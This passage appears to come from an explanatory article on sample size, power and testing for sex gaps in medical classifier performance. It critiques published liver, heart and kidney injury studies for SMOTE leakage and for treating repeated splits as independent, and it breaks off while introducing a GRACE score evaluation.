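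The size of the gap matters even more. Detecting a ten-point gap, 85% against 75%, requires about 250 ill people of each sex instead of 900. Detecting a 5-point gap when a 2-point gap is tolerated requires about 2,500, because the study must distinguish two gaps only 3 points apart. Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect of gap size with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. Its sensitivity was 11 points higher for white than for Black people, a gap that requires 1,379 people to detect. The gap in specificity was 3 points, which requires 6,540.

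These calculations depend on guesses about performance, which can come from earlier studies or a small pilot. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) shows how to account for uncertainty in these guesses. It also notes that an evaluator can set precision targets within subgroups as a fairness requirement.

### Including more women on purpose

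If women are 6% of the sample and the evaluator enrolls patients as they arrive, the formula gives about 88,000 people for the five-point gap. Only about 5,300 of them would be women, and the sample would include about 530 ill women and 8,300 ill men. Almost all of the extra effort goes into measuring the men's sensitivity far more precisely than the comparison requires. Even with an unlimited number of men, the study would need about 500 ill women.

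Sampling each sex separately avoids this. An evaluator with access to enough women can make them half the sample and bring the total back to 18,000 people. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split is in proportion to the square roots of the variances. Here that is 53% women, which reduces the sample by fewer than 100 people compared with an even split. The best split is less equal when prevalence differs between the sexes. If 10% of men but only 5% of women were ill, women should make up 61% of the sample.

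Oversampling does not bias the separate results for women and men if the evaluator picks patients at random within each sex, but it biases pooled results because the sample no longer has the clinic's mix of women and men. With equal numbers of each, the pooled sensitivity in this example would be 82.5%. In a clinic where women are 6% of patients, it would be 84.7%. The evaluator can recover the clinic's figure by giving each person a weight equal to their sex's share of the clinic divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.12 for a woman and 1.88 for a man. The weights make the pooled figure less precise. By a standard approximation, the 18,000 people would give a pooled estimate about as precise as one from 10,000 patients sampled without regard to sex. That loss of precision is acceptable if the purpose of the study is to compare the sexes.

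### Precision for calibration and AUROC

Evaluators who want good estimates for each sex, but have no particular gap in mind, can choose a width for the confidence interval instead of a power. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a width of 10 percentage points or less for measures such as sensitivity and PPV. For a sensitivity of around 80%, that takes about 250 ill people of each sex. The interval for the gap between the sexes would then still extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a gap of 5 points.

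Different figures can have very different requirements even for one model. Whittle and colleagues used a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of them. At a threshold of 10%, the model had a sensitivity of 98.8%, and 42 patients were enough for an interval 10 points wide. The NPV needed 933. (With so few patients and a sensitivity so close to 100%, the simple formula is itself unreliable, and they note that other requirements will usually decide the size of the study.)

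In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) had already calculated how many people are needed to evaluate the same model's calibration and ranking.

| Figure | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Of whom deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
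| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 2,137 | 918 |

These numbers are for one estimate in one population. To estimate the calibration slope as precisely for each sex, an evaluator would need about 949 women and 949 men, assuming the predicted risks were distributed the same way in both. If women were a fifth of the patients and the evaluator did not oversample them, the study would need about 4,700 patients.

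Riley and colleagues also simulated what happens when the sample is too small. They drew 100 samples of 100 patients each from a population in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. Separate curves for 100 women and 100 men could therefore easily show a large difference that was due only to chance.

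Gaps in AUROC are hard to detect too. Borchers simulated tests of ABROCA, the area between two groups' curves, with sample sizes typical of research on educational software. With 500 people per group, power reached 80% only when the groups' true AUROCs differed by 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 people in total. Power fell sharply when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and even 2,000 people were then too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. The formula that Riley and colleagues use for the standard error of the AUROC gives a consistent estimate for balanced data: detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,500 people per group when the AUROCs are near 0.75 and half the people in each group are ill.

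ABROCA is an area and can't be negative, so even two identical groups will almost always have a positive ABROCA in a sample. Large values can also arise by chance. Borchers found that ABROCA values follow no standard distribution and proposed a randomisation test, in which the evaluator shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the result exceeds the value from the real labels.

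### Testing the gap itself

Once the data are in, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the gap. Many evaluations instead compare the separate intervals for women and men. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), for example, counts a difference in sensitivity or specificity as substantial when the two groups' intervals do not overlap. This rule is too strict as a test of whether a gap exists, because the separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero. In the example with 20 ill women and 80 ill men, the intervals overlap, at 48% to 85% for women and 81% to 95% for men, but the interval for the gap is 2 to 42 points.

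Separate p-values for each sex can suggest that a classifier works for only one sex even when the results for both are similar. Suppose that a hospital requires a sensitivity above 80%, and that a classifier finds 216 of 240 ill men and 53 of 60 ill women. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from 80% as the one observed if the true sensitivity were 80%. The men's 90% is significantly above the standard (p = 0.0001), but the women's 88% is not (p = 0.11). A report might conclude that the classifier works for men but not for women, although the gap is less than 2 percentage points. The p-values differ mainly because there are four times as many men.

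When there is no convenient formula for the confidence interval, an evaluator can use the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gap between women and men. After a thousand or more repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) used this method to compare how well models read heart ultrasounds from female and male patients. The models did slightly better on female patients on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

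When some patients have several records, the bootstrap should draw patients and keep each patient's records together. Suppose each of the 60 ill women had three X-rays and the classifier flagged 126 of the 180. If the evaluator treated the images as 180 independent cases, the interval for sensitivity would narrow from 57.5–80.1% to 63–76%. But images of the same woman tend to give the same result, and if they always did, the extra 120 would add no information. Repeatedly splitting one data set into training and test sets creates a similar problem, because the results look like many observations but come from the same patients.

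### Many comparisons

An evaluator who compares ten independent figures at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gap even if the classifier treats the sexes identically. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, detecting the gap between 85% and 80% would then take about 1,500 ill people of each sex instead of 900. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the figures are related, as sensitivity and NPV are.

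Choosing one main figure before seeing the results avoids most of this problem, and researchers can usually choose it by considering the harm from each kind of error. They can then report the other figures with their intervals as supporting results. When there are too many comparisons for that, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With ten p-values, the limit is 0.5% for the smallest, 1% for the second smallest, and so on up to 5%. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, as does every smaller one. Roy and colleagues used this method across 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients.

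A search through many groups can easily settle on the wrong one. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) scored 158 groups of intensive-care patients by their mortality and by how much two models that predict death differed in AUROC. It corrected for multiple tests with a bootstrap that resampled patients, to allow for overlap between groups. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion. Only heart patients as a whole had both a statistically distinguishable result and adequate power. In simulations, the method also flagged very small groups too often. Ranking groups by the size of the gap tends to put small ones at the top, because their estimates vary most.

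### Showing that there is no gap

A non-significant test may only mean that the study was too small, so it does not show that a classifier works equally well for women and men. If the classifier in the 1,000-patient example had found 54 of the 60 ill women, sensitivity would have been 90% in both sexes. The observed gap would have been zero, but its interval would still have been −7 to 11 points.

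Roy and colleagues measured how much statistical significance depends on what the data can detect. For each way of grouping patients, they counted how many of the 16 diseases had a significant gap in error rates. The count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. When they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78. They point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no gap or the group was too small to reveal one.

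An evaluator who wants to claim that there is no meaningful gap needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be unimportant in practice, and then checks whether the whole interval for the gap lies inside it. Singh and colleagues describe this as swapping the hypotheses, so that the evaluator assumes unfairness until the data rule it out.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance, then compared results for women and men on their own company's product. The system checks whether a requested treatment meets an insurer's rules, and either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Among 6,505 cases with a recorded sex, the system's output differed from the nurse reviewers' decisions in 6.3% of men's cases and 5.8% of women's.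 The interval for the sex gap was −0.65 to 1.74 points, well inside the margin.

The statistical part of this claim is sound, but the margin is generous. With error rates near 6%, a margin of 5 points would accept a system with an error rate almost twice as high for one sex as for the other. The main measure also combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary referrals, so equal totals could hide opposite errors for women and men, just as equal accuracies can.

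For race, the interval was −4.8 to 3.7 points, also inside the margin. Selvaraj and colleagues still called the result inconclusive, because only 920 cases had a recorded race and the power to detect a gap of 5 points was 51%. Their caution was justified, because the interval widened to −4.7 to 5.5 and crossed the margin when they adjusted for the insurers' rules and for sex.

Showing that a gap is smaller than a given size usually takes more people than detecting a gap of that size. If sensitivity is really 80% in both sexes, a study needs about 1,350 ill people of each sex for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference falls entirely within 5 points of zero. If 10% of each sex is ill, that means testing about 27,000 people in total.

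### Is 100 per group enough?

Advice to include "at least 100 per group" can mean several things. Fagerland and colleagues use 100 as roughly the group size at which the Wald interval starts to contain the true difference as often as it should, though the interval can still be too wide to be useful. Riley and colleagues discuss a different rule, under which validating a model takes 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They consider it a starting point at best, since precision also depends on the distribution of predicted risks. For the covid-19 model, a sample with 100 outcomes would have 233 patients, about a quarter of the number they recommend. Neither rule concerns the power to detect a gap between groups.

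The table applies such numbers to the example where true sensitivity is 85% in men and 80% in women, and prevalence is 10%.

| People tested, each sex | Ill people, each sex | Interval if women's observed sensitivity is 80% | Power to detect the 5-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 49–94% | 6% | over 50 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71–87% | 15% | 16 points |
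| 2,000 | 200 | 74–85% | 26% | 11 points |
| 5,000 | 500 | 76–83% | 55% | 7 points |
| 9,000 | 900 | 77–82% | 80% | 5 points |

Comparing 100 women with 100 men is almost useless, because it would detect a gap only slightly more often than a test that ignored the data and declared one at random 5% of the time. A study of 100 ill women and 100 ill men could reveal a severe failure, such as a sensitivity of 85% in men and 65% in women, but it would miss a five-point gap in sensitivity about 85% of the time. In a screening programme that tests a million women, 10% of whom are ill, a five-point gap means 5,000 more missed cases than if the classifier worked equally well for both sexes.

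Many evaluators have to use an existing data set. Before they request the data, they can run the calculation in reverse, as Riley and colleagues recommend, and work out from its size how wide the intervals will be. With 60 ill women and 240 ill men, the 1,000-patient example had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 points if men's sensitivity was 90%. It was large enough to detect the 20-point gap, but would probably have missed a 10-point one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that even an extreme disparity may never produce conclusive evidence when a group has only a few people.

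## What did splitting by sex reveal in liver and heart disease classifiers trained on small datasets?

Much research on medical classifiers uses small public datasets because hospital records are confidential and hard to obtain. One popular dataset, the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, holds age, sex and eight blood measurements for 583 people, 416 of them with liver disease. Several research groups had trained classifiers on it and reported accuracies above 70%, but Straw and Wu (2022) found in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* that none had looked at differences between the sexes. The dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository now lists their article as the introductory paper.

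The dataset has 441 men, of whom 324 are ill, and 142 women, of whom 92 are ill. A program that labelled everyone ill would be correct for about 71% of these people, so an accuracy just above 70% on the original records is very little evidence that a classifier works.

### Four classifiers, one direction

Straw and Wu rebuilt four published kinds of classifier. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements, a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, a support vector machine draws a boundary between the ill and the healthy, and naive Bayes treats each measurement as a separate piece of evidence. They trained each classifier on 70% of the records, with both sexes together, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. A negative gap means the figure was higher for women.

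| Classifier | Pooled accuracy | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap | Miss rate gap | False alarm rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.2% | +3.0 | +6.8 | −21.0 | +7.4 |
| Logistic regression | 71.3% | −2.9 | +2.9 | −24.1 | +18.2 |
| Support vector machine | 79.4% | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.6 | +7.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 71.5% | −2.7 | +5.5 | −19.3 | +8.2 |

Accuracy differed between women and men by no more than 3 points, and was higher for men in one classifier and for women in three. In all four, women had a higher miss rate, by about 20 points in three of them, and men had more false alarms. Medical Xpress' *Gender bias revealed in AI tools screening for liver disease* (2022) gives miss rates of 44% for women and 23% for men, a difference that matches the random forest's.

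The evidence for a sex gap is weaker for the support vector machine. Its gap was only 2.6 points, and Straw and Wu reported p-values of 0.04 for sensitivity and 0.08 for the miss rate, which should be equal because the miss rate is one minus sensitivity.

Three further experiments changed the training data. In one, Straw and Wu added records until women were as numerous as men. In the other two they kept only the five most useful variables, with and without the added women. The miss rate gaps were:

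| Classifier | More men than women | Equal numbers | More men, five variables | Equal numbers, five variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −21.0 | −12.9 | −18.2 | −9.7 |
| Logistic regression | −24.1 | −29.2 | −21.2 | −15.5 |
| Support vector machine | −2.6 | +4.6 | −20.3 | −15.4 |
| Naive Bayes | −19.3 | −19.8 | −18.5 | −22.8 |

Women had the higher miss rate in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was the support vector machine trained on equal numbers of women and men with all the variables. In that second experiment, women's accuracy rose above men's in all four classifiers, by 6 to 11 points, but three of the four still missed a larger share of ill women than ill men. The women added to equalize the numbers were not real patients, so accuracy and miss rate might not diverge this way in real data.

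### Synthetic patients in the test data

Straw and Wu created the extra records with SMOTE, a method that picks a real record, finds a similar one and creates a new record with values between the two. They used it first to make healthy people as numerous as ill people, and then to make women as numerous as men.

| | Original records | After adding healthy people | After adding women |
|---|---|---|---|
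| Ill women | 92 | 92 | 187 |
| Healthy women | 50 | 145 | 408 |
| Ill men | 324 | 324 | 324 |
| Healthy men | 117 | 271 | 271 |
| Prevalence in women | 65% | 39% | 31% |
| Prevalence in men | 73% | 54% | 54% |

By the end, 607 of the 1,190 records were synthetic. It matters whether synthetic records are added before or after the data is split. An evaluator who splits the data first and adds synthetic records only to the training part still tests the classifier on real people. If the synthetic records are added first, some of them end up in the test set, and the classifier may have trained on the records they were made from. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training data.

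Straw and Wu describe the balancing before the splitting but never state the order outright. Their results make it fairly clear. In the first experiment, logistic regression had a sensitivity 24.1 points higher in men and a specificity 18.2 points lower. With the prevalences in the original records, the accuracy formula gives

men's accuracy − women's accuracy = 0.129 + 0.087 × (women's sensitivity − women's specificity)

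The bracketed term can't be less than −1, so men's accuracy would have to be at least 4 points higher than women's, but Straw and Wu report that it was 2.9 points lower. The prevalences in the table's middle column do fit the published figures. They imply that logistic regression missed about 57% of ill women and 33% of ill men, and wrongly classified about 8% of healthy women and 26% of healthy men as ill. So even the first experiment, which Straw and Wu call "unbalanced" because men outnumbered women, appears to have had synthetic healthy people in its test sets.

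On the original records, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of about 69% for men and 61% for women. Accuracy hid the gap in missed cases between women and men partly because the synthetic records of healthy people gave more weight to women's low false alarm rate.

The miss rates from the first experiment are more reliable. All the ill people in it were real, so synthetic cases could not inflate sensitivity. With equal numbers of women and men, about half of the ill women were synthetic and none of the ill men were. Leakage would then tend to lower women's miss rate and leave men's unchanged, mostly in classifiers flexible enough to memorise small regions of the data. The results follow this pattern. The gap between women's and men's miss rates shrank from 21 points to 13 for the random forest and changed sign for the support vector machine, but it did not shrink for logistic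 regression or naive Bayes, which are much less able to memorise.

Logistic regression became more accurate for both sexes when Straw and Wu equalised the numbers of women and men, with accuracy for women rising from 73.3% to 77.7%. The gain for women probably came from the changed mix of patients, although Straw and Wu took the results as a sign that helping women need not come at men's expense. By the same back-calculation as before, women's miss rate rose from about 57% to 62% and their false alarm rate fell from about 8% to 4%. If 39% of the women in the test data had still been ill, accuracy for women would have been 73.4%, almost exactly what it was before the numbers were equalised.

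The balancing also made sex a better predictor of disease. In the original records, prevalence was 9 percentage points higher in men. After both rounds of SMOTE it was 23 points higher, so a classifier given each patient's sex would learn to score women lower. When Straw and Wu selected five variables from the balanced data, sex ranked among the top two. They suggest that this may reflect biological differences in how the disease shows up in blood tests, but the balancing is a simpler explanation.

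Researchers still use synthetic balancing on Indian liver data, as in *Enhancing liver disease diagnosis with hybrid SMOTE-ENN balanced machine learning models* (2025). It is acceptable within the training set.

### Two heart disease datasets

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, also examined whether heart disease classifiers perform differently for women and men. They first reviewed 60 papers on heart failure classifiers and found only three that mentioned sex differences in performance. Then they rebuilt random forests on two public datasets, again with 100 random 70/30 splits.

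The first dataset has 299 patients with heart failure: 194 men, of whom 62 died, and 105 women, of whom 34 died. The outcome is death, so what Straw and colleagues call a missed diagnosis is a patient who died after the classifier had predicted survival. For the second dataset, on coronary artery disease, they trained on 522 records, which implies about 746 in total.

Pooled accuracy was 84% for heart failure and 86% for coronary disease, and for both conditions accuracy differed between women and men by less than 2 percentage points. Miss rates again differed more, and they depended heavily on the training data.

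| Training data | Heart failure, women | Heart failure, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 36.0% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Equal numbers, using SMOTE | 85.3% | 67.4% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Women only | 74.0% | 66.6% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Men only | 78.7% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.2% |

With the original mix, the false alarm rate was higher in men than in women, by 1 to 3 percentage points for heart failure and 4 to 5 for coronary disease, depending on the variables. Straw and colleagues published only these gaps, but the accuracies and miss rates for heart failure imply false alarm rates of about 9% in men and 8% in women.

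They tried each kind of training data with all the variables, all except sex, blood tests only, and clinical signs only. In the heart failure data, women's miss rate was significantly higher than men's in 13 of these 16 experiments. In the coronary data, women's miss rate was significantly higher in seven experiments and men's in eight, including every experiment that trained on women only or on equal numbers of women and men. Leaving out sex as a variable reduced the heart failure gap from 7.5 points to 3.8 but did not reduce the coronary gap, which went from 11.7 to 12.5.

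Training on equal numbers of women and men seems to have made the heart failure results much worse and the coronary disease results much better. Straw and colleagues attribute the poor heart failure results from single-sex training to smaller training sets. Smaller size can't explain the poor results with equal numbers, because that training set was larger than the original (272 records against 209). Straw and colleagues suggest that women's and men's data may contain conflicting signs of disease.

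The apparent improvement has the same flaw as the liver results. Straw and colleagues seem to have created the synthetic women before they split the data. The 272 records are 70% of 388, which is 194 men plus 194 women, but the dataset has only 105 real women. Pooled accuracy in that experiment, 76.0%, was also exactly halfway between the figures for women and men, as it would be if the test set had equal numbers of each. With the synthetic women added, the miss rate for women in the coronary data fell from 25% to 5%. But as Straw and colleagues point out, interpolating between women already in the dataset adds no information about women. When the forest was trained only on men, so that no woman in the test set had a near-copy in the training data, it missed 22% of ill women.

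Duplicate records may be another source of leakage. Straw and colleagues call the second dataset the Cleveland data, but Cleveland contributed only 303 records, so they must have used a larger, combined file. fedesoriano (2021) merged five such collections to create the *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset* and found 272 duplicates among 1,190 records. Straw and colleagues do not mention checking for duplicates. If any remained, the same patient could appear in both training and test data.

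Their last remedy was fair adversarial gradient tree boosting, which trains a classifier alongside a second model that predicts each patient's sex from the classifier's predictions. The classifier is penalised when the second model succeeds. Over ten splits of the coronary data, the average difference in miss rates between women and men fell from 28 points to 19, but accuracy also fell by 3.4 points. In the heart failure data, the average difference fell from 21 points to 20. These averages are hard to interpret because they ignore which sex had the higher miss rate in each split. A 20% test set from the heart failure data has about 7 women and 12 men who died. With so few deaths, the difference would average about 18 points by chance even if the true miss rate were one-third in both sexes.

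### One hundred splits of the same patients

Both studies report very small p-values for gaps measured on very few people. A 30% test set from the liver data has about 43 women, of whom about 28 are ill. If a classifier missed 12 of those 28, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 27% to 61%. In the heart failure data, a test set has about ten women who died, so missing one more or one fewer of them changes the miss rate by about 10 percentage points, which is more than the 7.5-point gap reported for that dataset.

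The p-values are small because the tests treated 100 splits as 100 independent observations. Straw and Wu used paired t-tests on the 100 pairs of results. Straw and colleagues used unpaired t-tests or a rank-based alternative, and called the repeated splitting bootstrapping, although a bootstrap draws patients with replacement. A t-test divides the standard deviation between results by the square root of the number of results, which is 10 here. That is correct when the results come from 100 separate groups of patients, but in these 100 splits each person is in the test set about 30 times, and any two training sets share most of their records. The 92 ill women in the liver data are tested about 2,800 times in total, but those tests are not 2,800 independent observations. With 10,000 splits the divisor would be 100, and almost any gap would become significant with no new patients.

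Statisticians have known about this for decades. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, showed that a t-test on repeated random splits too often finds a difference between two algorithms where none exists, and advised against using it. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed an approximate correction:

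standard error = standard deviation between splits × √(1 ÷ number of splits + test share ÷ training share)

The second term under the root does not shrink as the number of splits grows. With 100 splits of 70% and 30%, the root is 0.66 instead of 0.10, so the standard error is more than six times as large. Both papers are about comparing algorithms, but results for women and men from overlapping splits have the same problem. The table shows the heart data results with this correction, using the original mix of patients and assuming that the variation in women's results is independent of the variation in men's.

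| | Heart failure | Coronary disease |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of women's miss rate | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| Standard deviation of men's miss rate | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Gap | −7.5 | −11.7 |
| Standard error, splits treated as independent | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard error, corrected | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| Corrected 95% interval for the gap | −33 to +18 | −27 to +4 |

Both intervals include zero. The heart failure result is compatible with a much higher miss rate in women or a clearly higher one in men. The coronary result points more strongly to a higher miss rate in women, though possible duplicates make it less certain than its interval indicates.

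The evidence for the liver gap is stronger because the gap is larger and based on more ill people. Suppose a random forest was tested once on each of the original patients and missed 40 of the 92 ill women and 75 of the 324 ill men, close to the reported rates. The interval for the gap would be 9 to 31 points. The real uncertainty is larger because this interval leaves out the variation from training the classifier on different records. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of around 20 points, though it could easily explain the support vector machine's gap of 2.6 points.

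### What survives, and how to test it

The gap between women and men ran in the same direction for all four liver classifiers in the first experiment, so it is probably not a quirk of one algorithm. It could still be a quirk of these 92 women, because all four classifiers used the same data. The same caution applies to the agreement among 13 of the 16 experiments on the heart failure data. Agreement between datasets is better evidence because they contain different patients. When men outnumbered women as in the original data, women had the higher miss rate in all three datasets. If either direction were equally likely by chance, that would happen one time in eight.

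There is reasonable evidence that these classifiers missed more ill women than ill men in the Indian liver data, but only slight evidence of this in the heart data. The claims about remedies are much weaker because nearly all of them depend on test sets that probably contained synthetic records of women.

A replication on the same records would take little work. The evaluator would remove duplicates, split the patients before doing anything else, and use only the training part for SMOTE, variable selection and tuning. Cross-validation, which divides the patients into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn, would give every real patient exactly one prediction. The evaluator could then publish the four counts for each sex and bootstrap the whole procedure, including retraining, to get an interval for the gap. If the bootstrap drew a patient more than once, all copies of that patient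 would have to stay on the same side of each split.

The UCI heart disease data would need some cleaning first. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) is about a long-standing error in the dataset's documentation and cites a 2026 audit by Muzammal Hussain that covers leakage from duplicates, differences between hospitals and patterns of missing values.

None of this would show whether the gap exists in other patients. The evaluator needs new records from other hospitals to find that out. By the sample size formula in the previous section, about 75 ill people of each sex would be enough to detect a difference between miss rates of 44% and 23%. Detecting a difference between 40% and 30% would take about 350 of each sex, nearly four times as many ill women as the Indian dataset contains.

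## What have large clinical evaluations found when split by sex?

The liver and heart failure datasets each included fewer than 100 ill women. Hospital systems and national registries have records of hundreds of thousands of patients, so evaluators who use them do not need synthetic patients. But these records can still include too few ill women if most of the patients are men or the outcome is rare.

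### Kidney injury in US veterans

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but by then some of the damage is often hard to reverse. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.921. DeepMind used the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of them men. The model caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women, according to Cao (2024) in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*.

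A gap like that can arise without any fault in the model, because a single threshold tends to miss more cases in the group at lower risk. Among the veterans Cao studied, 3.6% of predictions for men and 2.0% of those for women were followed by kidney injury within 48 hours. With those rates, if a model were perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.82 in both sexes, with normally distributed scores of equal spread, a threshold that caught 56% of men's cases would catch about 37% of women's. DeepMind's gap was smaller, but its model still missed 55% of the episodes in women.

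DeepMind did not release the model, so Cao and her colleagues at the University of Michigan built an approximation. They published the work in 2022, and it forms a chapter of Cao's thesis. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees added one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The data covered one hospital stay for each of 278,813 veterans at 118 hospitals. Every six hours, for up to a week, their model predicted how severe a patient's kidney injury would be in the next 48 hours.

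The team tested the model on a fifth of the veterans (3,119 women and 52,627 men). They also had data on 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, half of them by women, and used 60% of these stays as a second test set. The table gives the AUROC by severity. Stage 1 starts when creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL or reaches 1.5 times the patient's usual level, and stage 3 starts when it reaches three times the usual level or 4 mg/dL.

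| Predicted injury | Veterans, women | Veterans, men | Michigan, women | Michigan, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 or worse | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Dialysis | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.955 |

The gap was largest at stage 3. Among veterans, the AUROC was 0.711 for women and 0.839 for men, a difference of 12.8 points. At Michigan, the AUROC for women was 6.4 points lower than for men. The pooled stage 3 AUROC among veterans was 0.834, so reporting it alone would have hidden the lower figure for women.

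The veterans' result is much less certain than the size of the study suggests. Cao's 95% interval for the women's 0.711 is 0.652 to 0.770, but it is calculated as if every six-hourly prediction were independent. Only 88 predictions for women in the test set preceded a stage 3 injury, and several of them could come from the same woman. In the full data, 94 women reached stage 3 and had 404 such predictions, or about four each, so the 88 probably came from about 20 women. If repeated predictions for the same patient added no information, the interval for the gap would run from about zero to 26 points.

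By the same reasoning, the Michigan test set had around 730 women's stays and 1,000 men's stays with a stage 3 injury, which gives an interval of roughly 4 to 9 points. So there is good evidence that this model ranked women less accurately than men for severe injury at Michigan, but only suggestive evidence that it did so among the veterans.

Cao measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted and observed risk across ten groups of predictions. For any kidney injury among veterans, this error was 0.43 percentage points in women and 0.21 in men. Because the measure ignores the direction of each error, chance inflates it, especially in small groups. The calibration plot shows that the model overestimated women's risk. Cao suggests that miscalibration in women could fit with DeepMind's lower sensitivity in women, but overestimating risk would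 push more women above a threshold, which would raise sensitivity.

These results are for an approximation of DeepMind's model, not the model itself. The approximation used 1,467 predictors, compared with DeepMind's 3,599, and lacked diagnosis codes. Its AUROC for any injury among veterans was 0.820, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's version with decision trees. Cao does not report the approximation's sensitivity by sex, so its miss rates for women and men remain unknown.

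### Ten more trees

If the model did badly in women because it was trained on so few of them, data from a hospital with as many women as men should help. Cao's team therefore continued training the model on 33,077 Michigan stays. Training stopped after adding ten trees to the original 160. The table shows the sex gap in AUROC, in points, before and after this additional training.

| Predicted injury | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Veterans, before | Veterans, after |
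|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 or worse | −0.4 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
| Stage 2 or worse | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Stage 3 or worse | +6.4 | +3.0 | +12.8 | +13.8 |
| Dialysis | −0.1 | −1.0 | +6.1 | +4.6 |

At Michigan, women's AUROC for stage 3 rose from 0.763 to 0.855 and men's from 0.827 to 0.886, which halved the gap. Much of the benefit probably came from local data and not from the extra women, because the AUROC for stage 2 rose by 16 points in both sexes even though there had been almost no gap to close. The AUROC for predicting dialysis fell by about 2 points with the new trees.

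Among the veterans, the extra trees do not seem to have narrowed the gap. Cao writes that they made it worse, but the stage 3 gap widened by only one point, in a comparison that depends on about 20 women.

Cao then asked whether women at Michigan were easier to predict. Her team drew a sample of 3,119 Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. With the extended model, the AUROC for stage 3 was 0.856 in this sample and 0.691 in the female veterans. Cao concludes that differences in how the veterans' hospitals treat women are a more likely cause than differences between the patients. But the two groups of women were matched on only four characteristics and may differ in many others. The AUROC for men was also almost 6 points lower among veterans than at Michigan.

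*An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, a University of Michigan press article about the study, rules out low sample size as an explanation for the gap. Cao is more careful. She argues that having few women in the training data cannot fully explain the gap, but accepts that having few cases in the test data may have distorted the measurement.

### Deaths after a heart attack

A patient whose heart attack does not show ST elevation on the electrocardiogram usually needs a procedure less urgently, so doctors have time to choose a treatment. International guidelines recommend estimating the patient's risk of dying in hospital with the GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score. Version 2.0 of the score combines age, heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, signs of heart failure, cardiac arrest, another electrocardiogram change and troponin, a protein that injured heart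 muscle releases. If the risk is above 3%, the guidelines favour early invasive management, in which a cardiologist examines the heart's arteries through a catheter and reopens them if necessary.

Developers built and tested the GRACE score mostly on men. *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022) evaluated it in 420,781 patients, including 151,314 women, from national registries in the UK and Switzerland. More than 8,000 of the women died in hospital, so this study did not have the veterans study's problem of small numbers.

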